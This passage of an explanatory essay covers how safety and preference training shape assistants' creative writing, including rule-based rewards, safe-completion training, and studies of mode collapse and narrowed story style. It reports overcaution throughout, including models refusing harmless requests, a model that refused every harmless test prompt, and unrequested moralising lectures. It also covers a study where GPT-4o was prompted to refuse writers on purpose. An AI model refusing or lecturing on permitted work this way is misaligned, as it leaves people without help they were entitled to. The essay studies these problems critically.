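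*R*_total = *R*_helpful + *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*φ*ₙ

*R*_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Most of the *φ* values are the grader's probabilities, and the rest combine those probabilities into an estimate of the reply's overall quality, such as the probability that it is ideal. Each weight *w* sets how much its *φ* value raises or lowers the reward.

To find suitable weights, the researchers generated four replies to each prompt. For a request that the assistant should refuse, these might be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a reply containing the forbidden material. They then adjusted the weights so that better replies would outscore worse ones by at least one point. For a better reply *a* and a worse reply *b*, the penalty during this adjustment is

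max(0, 1 + *R*_total(*b*) − *R*_total(*a*))

Suppose, for example, that someone asks for instructions for a crime, and the helpfulness model gives 1.5 points to a reply with full instructions, 0.7 to a refusal that scolds the user and 0.5 to a plain refusal. With no other reward, training would favour the instructions. If refusing adds 4 points and criticising the user subtracts 2, the plain refusal rises to 4.5, the scolding refusal rises to 2.7 and the instructions stay at 1.5. Each reply now scores more than one point higher than the next, so the penalty is zero.

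Small statements suit this purpose because language models are better at answering a narrow question, such as whether a reply contains an apology, than at grading a whole reply against a long policy. The grader still has to be capable, since the largest model judged 93.6% of the statements correctly on examples the researchers had labelled by hand, and the smallest only 43.8%. The researchers needed only 518 labelled replies and could revise a rule without collecting thousands of new judgements.

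They compared the method with training on helpfulness data alone and with training that also used safety judgements from experienced human annotators. Members of the research team rated the replies without knowing which model had written them. The test had 283 requests the models should answer and 70 they should refuse.

| Training | Replies free of forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused |
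|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety judgements | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training on human safety judgements made the model refuse about 15% of the harmless requests, compared with 3% for rule-based rewards. But it also made the model safer. On a set of unsafe requests from real users, 99.8% of replies were free of forbidden content after training on human judgements, compared with 96.0% with the rules. Mu and colleagues put more weight on a combined score for safety and helpfulness, on which the rules did better. A developer who considers one unsafe reply far worse than a mistaken refusal might still choose the human judgements.

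Even the figures for the model trained on human judgements come from a second attempt. The first such model refused every harmless request in the test. The annotators had followed detailed guidelines, but nobody had told them how often to include a bad refusal among the replies to harmless requests, and only a third of those requests came with one. As a result, the reward model's training data contained three times as many examples in which refusing was right as in which it was wrong, and the model scored mistaken refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers corrected the imbalance by adding refusals from a list of about 50 as examples of bad replies to harmless requests.

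Rule-based rewards were not clearly better than human judgements at improving the tone of refusals. In medium-sized models, training on human judgements produced an ideal hard refusal 93.8% of the time, compared with 76.7% for rule-based rewards and 0% for helpfulness data alone. An ideal refusal had to be free of criticism and other faults. The annotators also followed guidelines for marking down bad refusals, so defining the fault may have mattered more than whether a person or a model checked for it.

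Safety tuning may not be the only source of caution. A model trained only on helpfulness data, with nothing about safety, gave fewer unsafe replies after reinforcement learning than before. Mu and colleagues suspect that the data encouraged politeness in general, and that politeness goes along with safer behaviour. If they are right, an assistant trained without any safety examples could still be somewhat cautious.

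The experiments did not measure story quality. The researchers expect rules to work less well for subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, because good writing is hard to reduce to true-or-false statements. They suggest using rules for faults that are easy to detect, such as slang in a formal essay, and human judgements for qualities such as coherence. A rule against unrequested moral advice at the end of a story would fit that approach, but the researchers did not try one.

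### Judging the answer instead of the request

Rule-based rewards still depend on sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. OpenAI moved away from this sorting with GPT-5, released in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a question about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. When the question read like a technical exercise, OpenAI's o3 model calculated the current and recommended a battery. When the user asked how to "light a pyrogen at a distance", o3 refused, although both versions called for the same information. Its response depended on how suspicious the user sounded, and too little on what the answer would enable someone to do.

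Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between answering fully, giving general information without dangerous detail, and declining while offering an alternative. In reinforcement learning, two reward models then score each reply from 0 to 1. One scores its safety, *s*, and the other its helpfulness, *h*. The final reward is their product:

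*r* = *h* × *s*

Multiplying the scores means that an answer can't make up for being dangerous by being very helpful. Suppose a thriller writer asks for a scene in which a burglar disables an alarm. A scene with exact working instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A tense scene that keeps the method vague, which most thriller readers would prefer anyway, could score 0.8 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.8.

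OpenAI also relaxed its policy on crime. The old policy had the model refuse anything too close to a request for advice on wrongdoing. The new one bases refusal on whether the answer would make a crime materially easier to commit. The model may therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves work, which is often all a crime writer needs. It should still refuse someone who states an intention to cause harm. In fiction, the character usually states the intention, so the model has to work out whether the user shares it.

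To test the approach, the researchers trained two versions of a model resembling o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, one using refusals and the other safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, although those models differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, and a reasoning model graded the replies.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same when prompts were plainly harmless or malicious. Graders also rated the helpfulness of safe replies from 1 to 4, and safe-completion training raised those ratings slightly on harmless and ambiguous prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

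People who did not know OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions when they compared replies to 2,000 prompts related to crime. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%, and the rest were ties. GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 by similar margins.

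Yuan and colleagues did not test creative writing as a category. About 67% of the prompts concerned crime and other wrongdoing, 14% hate, 10% sensitive information and 9% erotic content. Some prompts may have asked for fiction, but the paper reports no separate results for it, so the improvement for writers is plausible but unmeasured.

The scoring also rates a lecture as more helpful than a plain refusal. On the four-point scale used in the tests, an outright refusal gets 1, while a reply that doesn't help with the task but "educates the user on safety or improves their well-being" gets 2. Replies like this probably account for some of the large gain on malicious prompts, since the researchers say the model offered safety cautions and alternatives where it would previously have refused. The training reward similarly gives credit for indirect help, which includes supporting the user's well-being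 and explaining a refusal well.

One of the researchers' training examples shows the result. A user asks whether they can pay for gum and walk out with earbuds hidden in their bag. The model answer declines, mentions "the obvious ethical issues", describes the legal consequences and advises the user to save up and buy the earbuds. It resembles Anthropic's shoplifting answer from three years earlier, though it is more specific and doesn't mention food banks. A would-be thief might learn something from it, but a writer whose teenage character asks the same question needs to work out what the character does next.

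Unlike rule-based rewards, the safe-completion formula has no separate term for judgemental language. The helpfulness score may discourage some of it, because moralising seldom helps with the task. But when the safety policy rules out a direct answer, giving advice is one of the few ways left to raise the reward. Safe-completion training should therefore reduce flat refusals more reliably than it reduces lectures.

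### What companies intend and what their models do

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, among other changes. Such guidance makes sense for questions of fact, but it could affect writers if a model also applies it to fiction, which depends on false premises. One such premise was a childhood fear of bananas, which one model declined to elaborate on.

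Anthropic moved further from its 2022 approach in January 2026, when it turned away from training Claude to follow a simple list, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* argues that thoroughly explaining the company's intentions and reasons is more likely to instil good values. This could help reduce lectures in particular, because a model that has learned the purpose of warnings might recognise that a ghost story doesn't need one. An instruction to avoid preachiness doesn't specify when a warning would be welcome.

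Anthropic says its constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". *Claude's Constitution* (2026) adds that the company has some specialised models that the document doesn't fully fit. Better principles also can't change what a separate filter blocks, and the filter accounted for many of Claude Opus 5's refusals in Jordan's tests.

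Lectures are harder to count than refusals. A program can search replies for "I'm sorry, but I can't", but it will miss a model that avoids a request without such a phrase. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, encountered this problem with Chinese models and political questions. One Qwen model responded to a sensitive question with an official-sounding statement about a healthy and positive internet. The researchers therefore used a language model as a judge to look for refusals that take the form of propaganda, a change of subject or missing information.

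By that standard, even a warmly phrased reply is a refusal if it offers moral advice instead of a scene. A scene with a moral attached is harder to classify, because the assistant did what the writer asked. A test for lecturing would need a separate question about unrequested advice, similar to the statement about judgemental language in OpenAI's rules.

### Refusals that might help a writer

In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) asked whether an assistant should sometimes refuse a writer on purpose. They were responding to concerns that writers rely too heavily on AI and settle for its first suggestions. Writers can easily ignore warnings and guiding questions while the assistant still does the work. A refusal interrupts them completely, and might prompt them to consider what they would rather do themselves.

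The researchers gave GPT-4o system prompts that made it refuse innocuous requests, such as writing the start of a story. Depending on the prompt, the assistant explained that an AI lacks the necessary abilities, argued that the request was inappropriate and would have a downside for the writer, or suggested three activities that didn't involve AI. It either refused at once or first asked why the writer wanted help, and its tone was standard, humorous, romantic, inspirational or criticising. Twenty-two creative writers responded to these refusals at different stages of their work, from planning to revision.

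In one example, a user supplies two paragraphs, one about a narrator who runs into an invisible wall and another about a programmer who notices a faulty line of data, and asks for three outlines that would connect them. The standard version of the assistant refuses, saying that relying on AI "diminishes the creative process". It then recommends keeping a journal, visiting a café or park, and reading a short story, and lists the benefits of each. The humorous version compares the request to asking a toaster to DJ a wedding.

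The standard reply does nearly everything writers dislike in safety refusals. It turns down a harmless request, tells the writer what is good for them and suggests taking a walk. Yet the study found that refusals could encourage useful reflection when they suited the writer. This depended partly on the stage of the work, since someone still gathering ideas needs different help from someone choosing between them. It also depended on what the writer believed about good writing and what role they wanted the AI to play.

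Comments from eight writers in a preparatory study help explain the difference. One said a refusal needed "a reasonable reason" to be acceptable, and that a question about their motives made it gentler. Another said the question could help them reflect on their approach. A safety refusal that misreads a story doesn't meet the first writer's condition, because its reason is wrong. The writer who created the baker can't learn anything about the scene from a warning about the mistreatment of human remains.

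The study is a poor basis for making assistants refuse more often. It collected writers' reactions, including their guesses about how they would respond later in a project, and wasn't designed to test whether refusals improved their stories. The writers' preferences also varied too much for one style of refusal to suit everyone. Qin and colleagues see a use for adjustable levels of compliance, from an ordinary assistant to one that refuses. A writer could ask for resistance while planning a novel and turn it off when they wanted a scene written.

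## How preference training narrows what a model writes

An assistant that neither refuses nor lectures can still write nearly the same story every time. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three openings that a model wrote for a story about a bear. Each begins "The old bear ambled through", and in each the bear has walked the same path for fifteen or twenty years. The paper also includes five attempts at a coffee joke, all of which end in the same pun on "mugged". Researchers mostly call this narrowing mode collapse, after the mode, or most probable outcome. Preference training can cause it even if no one involved wants the model to play it safe, and the mathematics of the training explains how.

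### What the training maximises

As well as raising the assistant's reward scores, RLHF keeps the assistant close to an earlier version of itself, called the reference model. This is usually the version that SFT produced. In symbols, training looks for the model π that maximises

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here *x* is a request, *y* is an answer and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for that answer. E stands for the average over requests and over the answers that the model gives. The reference model is π_ref, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model being trained answers *x* with *y*. The KL divergence measures how far the two models have moved apart. For one request it is

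KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(*y* | *x*) · log[π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)]

with the sum running over all possible answers. It is zero if both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model favours answers that were unlikely before. The positive number β sets the price of moving away.

Without the KL penalty, a model's best strategy would be to find the highest-scoring answer and give it every time. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this collapse onto one answer unavoidable when training maximises reward alone. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards collapse to the reward term, which the penalty only counteracts.

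With the penalty, the best possible model has an exact formula, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives in a few steps. For one request, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(*y* | *x*) · {*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log[π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)]}

Since *r* is the same as β log exp(*r*/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(*y* | *x*) · log{π(*y* | *x*) / [π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)]}

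The expression in square brackets is not yet a set of probabilities, because its values for the different answers don't add up to 1. Dividing each value by their sum, *Z*(*x*), turns them into probabilities. If π∗ is the name for the result, the whole quantity becomes

−β · KL(π ‖ π∗) + β log *Z*(*x*)

Training can't change *Z*(*x*), which depends only on the rewards and the reference model. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models are identical. The best possible model is therefore π∗ itself:

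π∗(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

At the optimum, the reference model's probability for each answer is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with that answer's reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as tilting the original model by the reward. DPO aims at the same optimum.

The effect on variety is easiest to see by comparing two answers, *a* and *b*, to the same request:

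π∗(*a*) / π∗(*b*) = [π_ref(*a*) / π_ref(*b*)] · exp[(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))/β]

If the two answers have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and they keep their original odds. If β is small, even a slight difference in reward can change the odds greatly. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) sets β to 0.05, so a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds by about 7.4.

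Rewarding several good answers equally doesn't guarantee variety. If the reference model already strongly prefers one of them, the optimum preserves that preference. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the objective itself reduces variety, whichever algorithm the developer uses. They find a concentrated optimum in common settings, including when every correct answer earns the same reward and the penalty for departing from the reference model is weak.

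### Why judges favour familiar text

Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before and to think better of text that is easy to process. Zhang and colleagues reason that judges comparing two equally good answers will therefore tend to pick the more familiar one. They call this typicality bias, and add it to the reward as a separate term:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_true(*x*, *y*) + α log π_ref(*y* | *x*) + ε(*x*)

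The first term is the answer's real quality. The second represents its familiarity, on the assumption that a model trained on an enormous amount of text gives higher probabilities to more typical writing. α is the strength of the bias. The last term is noise that depends only on the request, so it doesn't affect a comparison between two answers.

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum produces the factor exp[(α/β) log π_ref], which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. The formula already contains π_ref once, so the powers add:

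π∗(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*)^(1 + α/β) · exp(*r*_true(*x*, *y*)/β)

The sign ∝ means the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so among them training raises each original probability to the power 1 + α/β. When α is above zero, this makes the likely answers more likely and the unlikely ones rarer.

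To find out whether α really is above zero, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and for helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings. Two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, supplied the average log-probability per token of each answer. The researchers then looked for the value of α that best predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness rating, using the standard formula for turning a difference in reward into a probability of winning:

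P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / [1 + exp(−α · *d*)]

where *d* is the average log-probability of *a* minus that of *b*. If familiarity made no difference, α would be zero and each answer would win half the time. The estimates were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. One standard deviation of extra typicality raised an answer's odds of winning by 42% and 47% respectively.

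In four other preference datasets, tested with five smaller base models, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the combination of dataset and model. Chance would give 50%. This check is weaker because it did not match the answers for correctness. GPT-4 was the judge in one of the datasets, so that result does not directly measure human taste.

These results are good evidence that the bias exists but a poor guide to its size in fiction. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or relevance, and a base model probably also assigns higher probability to clear, relevant text, so some of α may reflect real quality. Matching answers on correctness also makes less sense when the answers are stories.

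A developer also can't simply put 0.57 into the exponent, because the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which for a 300-token scene is 300 times the average. Taken literally, the formula would favour short answers, since each added token lowers the answer's probability. Yet Kirk and colleagues observe that models trained with RLHF tend to write longer ones. Judges may like length enough to outweigh the effect, or they may respond to how familiar each phrase is rather than to the probability of the whole answer.

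A better reward model would not solve the problem, because it would reproduce the judges' taste more faithfully. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also makes this point and adds that collecting more judgements does not remove the effect.

### Three good continuations

Suppose the reference model has three equally good ways to continue the story of the baker and her husband's ashes, and that α/β is 2. Training then cubes each probability. The cubes add up to 0.160, so dividing each by 0.160 gives the new probabilities.

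| Continuation | Before | Cubed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baker confesses to the priest | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.78 |
| The village demands more of the same bread | 0.30 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| The dead man's creditor refuses toast | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

Researchers often summarise such a change with the effective number of options, which is the exponential of the entropy:

exp(−Σ *p* log *p*)

The effective number of continuations is 3 when three are equally likely and 1 when one is certain. In this example it falls from 2.8 to 1.9. All three continuations are still possible, but a writer who asks for twenty drafts can expect the creditor in only one, instead of four. A writer who asks for a single draft will probably get the confession and not see the alternatives.

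The loss compounds over a longer story. If the plot had ten independent choices like this one, the effective number of different stories would fall from about 30,000 to about 620.

None of this requires a safety goal. The creditor is only a little less familiar than a guilty widow and a priest. He isn't dangerous, offensive or badly written, and nobody told the judges to mark him down. If a developer removed every safety example from the training data but kept the same judges, the calculation would not change. Safety judgements can narrow the choice further by adding more differences in reward, but the process already favours the confession without them.

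A stronger penalty would preserve more variety. If β were four times as large, α/β would be 0.5 and the effective number of options would be about 2.6. But β divides an answer's real quality as well as its familiarity, so the model would also learn less of what the judges rightly preferred.

### Evidence from trained models

Kirk and colleagues made an early comparison that separates the effects of preference training from those of SFT. They used SFT to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, released in 2023, to summarise Reddit posts, and then trained that version further with RLHF. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT summaries, though they contradicted one another about as often. GPT-4 rated the RLHF summaries higher, so RLHF had improved quality but reduced variety.

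RLHF also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. To test whether the reward model alone explained this, the researchers had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest reward. From one post to the next, the chosen summaries varied at least as much in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries, so something in the reinforcement learning must have contributed to the similarity. In a more extreme case of one style spreading across unrelated requests, Anthropic's over-trained assistants of 2022 added the same reassurance to most of their replies.

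The result may not carry over to fiction. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF in models trained to follow general instructions. They suspect that their measures work best on short texts and that RLHF's longer answers interfered with the comparison. Stories are longer than summaries, so measuring their variety would present the same difficulty.

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) applied the effective number of options to individual tokens. Their measure, the branching factor, is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, averaged over an answer. In Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, it was typically two to five times lower after post-training, and at the start of an answer it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or prompt detail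 did. The tasks included story writing, news writing and exam questions.

This comparison covers everything between the base model and the finished assistant, including safety tuning. Preference training is not the only cause of the drop, since SFT caused the larger share of it in several of the models that Yang and colleagues examined stage by stage.

The researchers also found narrowing that post-training doesn't cause. The branching factor usually falls as an answer gets longer, even in base models and even when the prompt is a string of random characters, because each new token limits what can plausibly follow. When they replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then declined again. Unexpected news in the middle of a task had a similar effect, although a smaller one in models with heavier post-training. A writer who adds a surprising event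 may therefore get a wider range of continuations for a few sentences, though random tokens only roughly approximate a plot twist.

The first words of an answer seem to have a large effect on how predictable the rest is. Yang and colleagues had the base version of Llama 3 70B write, with a small assistant model supplying a single word wherever the base model was very unsure how to continue. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the base model's branching factor soon dropped. The researchers suggest that post-training mainly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", which lead to predictable continuations already present in the base model.

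Chat formatting may narrow a model's writing in the same way. A chat model receives each conversation in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. Zhang and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (Yun et al., 2025) for the view that rigid templates restrict a model's creativity. The template is present from the first word of every answer, even when the request has nothing to do with safety.

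Base models write more varied answers than assistants do, but the answers are often worse. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, collected ten answers to each of a set of open-ended requests and counted the distinct ones. The base version of Llama 3 8B averaged 8.13 distinct answers and the assistant version 2.58. However, a separate reward model gave the assistant's answers an average quality score of 7.62 and the base model's 1.28. The reward model may itself score familiar text higher, which would exaggerate the gap, but this typicality bias is unlikely to account for such a large difference. Base models also often stray from the request.

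### Different models, similar answers

Asking a second assistant for ideas helps less than a writer might expect. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to "Write a metaphor about time" and collected fifty answers from each. Plotted by meaning, the 1,250 answers formed two visible groups, a larger one centred on time as a river and a smaller one on time as a weaver.

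The researchers did the same with 100 open-ended requests that resembled real users' questions. A program gave each pair of answers a higher score the closer their meanings were. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request averaged above 0.8. Answers paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but answers to one request shouldn't be expected to score that low, because they naturally share a subject.

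Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in different countries, both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" to describe a collection of phone cases. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page. The fifty most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average.

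Typicality bias could produce this agreement. Developers train base models on much of the same public text, so all the models probably learn the same common metaphors, and sharpening would push each assistant towards the same few. Jiang and colleagues mention other possibilities, including shared sources of training data and training on text written by other models. They did not try to separate these causes.

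Their study also tested whether reward models give similar scores to equally good answers. For each of 50 requests, they collected 25 human ratings of each of 15 answers, and 25 judgements of each of 10 pairs. They then compared the average ratings with scores from language models, from six leading reward models and from four models acting as judges. The scores followed human opinion less closely when people rated the answers about equally, and when people disagreed about which was better.

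Part of this decline is a statistical effect. When researchers select answers with nearly equal ratings, the remaining differences are small and partly accidental, so even an excellent reward model would match them less well. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern with several ways of selecting the answers, but any such selection has this effect. The finding still matters for training, because the optimum multiplies an answer's odds by an exponential of its reward. If people like the river and the weaver equally but the reward model scores the river slightly higher, training can make the weaver rare. A consistent error in the reward model is enough to cause this, even without a bias towards familiar text.

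### Where the formula stops

The formula for π∗ describes the best possible result of training, which real training does not reach. The derivation assumes that a model can produce any set of probabilities, but an actual model has a limited number of weights, and developers train it for a limited time on a sample of requests.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses what may happen when a model can't reach the optimum, in the simple case where an answer is either right or wrong. The ideal model would give only right answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference model. If the model being trained can't represent that ideal, a small β pushes it towards a few right answers that it can produce reliably. Real training could therefore narrow a model's writing more than the formula implies, but this is a theoretical prediction about the direction of the effect, not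 a measurement of stories.

When Kirk and colleagues increased β, the summaries became less varied, a more direct conflict with the formula. A larger β strengthens the penalty for moving away from the SFT model, so it should preserve more variety. The summaries also got worse, as expected. The researchers don't settle why variety fell, but a developer evidently can't count on restoring it just by strengthening the penalty.

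The formula also doesn't determine which answer the reference model favours, which depends on the training data and the exact request. It predicts that when answers are equally good and there is a bias towards familiar ones, the favourite will become even more likely. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to name a US state, it answered California 95% of the time. New York came first in the public collection of training text they used for comparison, perhaps because a place can appear often in print without being the most likely answer to a question.

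Sharpening is an even less convincing explanation for habits that are unusual in human writing. If the reference model most often named the baker Mary, raising its probabilities to a higher power would make Mary even more frequent. If the assistant instead keeps naming her Elara, which few novelists do, the habit must have another source. The name may have been common in the SFT examples, or the reward model may have given higher scores to a style of story in which such names occur.

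## What each stage of training does to stories

The formula for narrowing predicts that preference training makes a model's favourite continuations more common. It doesn't give the size of the effect in fiction or cover the other stages of training. Researchers can investigate both by giving the same task to an openly published base model and to the versions saved after SFT, preference training and RLVR. Their results confirm that preference training narrows stories, but SFT also has a large effect, and base models already favour some of the same ideas.

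### One story continued by four versions of a model

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, collected 3,023 stories that *The New Yorker* published between 1945 and 2019, 230 that writers produced from prompts in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can post fiction. They cut each story off after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences. The base version of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR each finished the story five times from every cut, and the researchers compared these continuations with the author's own ending.

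The four versions share the same base model, so differences between them can't come from the model's design or the text it first learned from. However, the base model received only the story so far, while the others were also told to continue it to its conclusion in the same tone, style and voice.

The first measure concerned how a story moves between topics. A program represented the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers, and the researchers calculated the distance *d* from each sentence to the next. They then divided the spread of these distances by their average:

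unevenness = standard deviation of *d* / mean of *d*

The result is high if a story stays on one subject for several sentences and then jumps to another, and low if every sentence moves about the same distance.

A classifier labelled each sentence with one main emotion. Li and colleagues grouped anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust as conflict, and put confusion, curiosity, realisation and surprise in a second group, because both are sources of tension in theories of narrative. They measured how much style varied from story to story with another program, which represented how sentences were written regardless of their subject. The table gives the results for the *New Yorker* stories.

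| | Authors | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences of conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Sentences of surprise or curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Variation in style between stories (authors = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

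The final model's average jump between topics was slightly longer than the authors' (1.167 against 1.133), but its jumps were more alike. The order of its sentences also mattered less. When the researchers shuffled the sentences within each continuation, the authors' endings lost 0.023 of their unevenness and the final model's lost only 0.005.

Some of the paired endings show this. In one story, friends are drinking together before an election. The author jumps from that night to election day without a transition, while the final model keeps the friends drinking and planning a street dance. In another, a snorkeller is floating happily when the author interrupts with the clang of the boat's lunch bell. The model instead has a shadow slide across the sand and builds suspense. Its version is easy to follow and arguably more exciting, but it stays in one mood. Li and colleagues chose these pairs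 because they differed so much, so the pairs illustrate the measure but don't show how common such differences are.

The emotional changes came in two steps. Nearly half of the base model's sentences contained conflict, and SFT cut this to about a tenth. Surprise and curiosity remained above the authors' level until DPO roughly halved them. The final model still wrote slightly more sentences of fear or anxiety than the authors did (10.3% against 8.0%) and of sadness or loss (10.9% against 8.6%). A model like this would probably write readily about the baker's grief for her husband, but it might be less ready to write a quarrel among her customers over the bread.

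The base model's wide variation in style is partly an artefact of short samples. It wrote only about 12 sentences per *New Yorker* ending, compared with the human authors' 56, and an average over so few sentences is unreliable. When the researchers based every average on eight sentences, the base model's variation fell from about six times the human authors' to 2.5 times, and the final model's also fell, to 0.29 times. The researchers also set the models to pick unlikely words more often than usual, which may have made the base model's writing more erratic.

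Li and colleagues also gave the base model, without any further training, the same instruction as the tuned versions. In a separate comparison on the *New Yorker* stories, the instruction alone cut the base model's variation in style from 3.02 to 0.70 times the human writers'. The SFT version scored 0.52 and the DPO version 0.34. Much of what looks like an effect of SFT on style may therefore come from asking for a story instead of supplying the start of one. The instruction hardly changed style in the other two collections, and it didn't make the topic jumps more even in any of the three.

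A writer who asks for several drafts will care most about how much the five continuations of a single opening differed. Their style varied 17% less after SFT than in the base model, 63% less after DPO and 57% less after RLVR. Most of the loss came from DPO, as expected from the formula for narrowing, and RLVR caused no further loss.

The tuned model also wrote in much the same style whatever story it was continuing, even though it was given up to 90% of the story and told to imitate it. The human-written stories in *The New Yorker* were very different in style from those in the other two collections, with a distance of up to 0.61 on the researchers' scale, but the final model's continuations of the three collections were at most 0.01 apart. The magazine's stories changed most as a result. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together fell from 41% of sentences to 21% in those stories, but only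 from 23% to 17% in the StoryStar ones.

### Is it just good editing?

Editors also tone down melodrama, steady erratic prose and make a style consistent, and a base model that fills half its sentences with conflict could benefit from that kind of editing. But Li and colleagues argue that post-training went too far. It made the model more muted than the human authors, and they claim it left the model further from human emotion than the base model was.

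Their own figures support only part of this. The final model was too subdued, but it was closer to the authors than the base model was on conflict and surprise. On conflict, the base model was 27 percentage points above the authors, and the final model was 12 points below. On surprise and curiosity, the gap shrank from about 12 points to about 8. Only neutral narration ended further from the authors' level, by less than a point.

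Going too far may also be specific to OLMo. The researchers compared base and tuned versions of three other models on the *New Yorker* stories, adding up conflict, surprise and curiosity. The figures vary because each comparison used a different selection of stories.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6% | 38.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 35.3% | 37.2% |
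| Gemma 3 12B | 55.1% | 32.8% | 33.1% |

In these models, post-training brought the emotional level close to the authors' level, as a good editor might. But it also made topic jumps more even in all three, and so less like the authors', although the change in Gemma was tiny.

Li and colleagues' better argument is that the magazine's stories had already been professionally edited and still had uneven rhythms and varied styles. Post-training roughly doubled the distance between OLMo's style and that of the magazine's stories, from 0.25 to 0.52, though the base model's style may have seemed close only because it was so scattered that it overlapped with everything. Over the same training, the distance to the workshop stories fell from 0.088 to 0.018, so if post-training resembles editing, it edits towards competent, ordinary fiction.

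Nobody read the continuations to judge whether they were dull, and the researchers make no claim about quality. A steadier story may be better. The researchers also didn't separate the possible causes within each stage, which include the judges' taste, businesslike examples in the SFT data and safety examples. The programs that measured topic and style were trained mostly on web text, so they may exaggerate how far the model's writing is from literary prose. The emotion classifier put 66% of test sentences in the right group. If it misclassifies human authors and models equally often, its mistakes should obscure a difference between them more than create one.

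### What readers preferred

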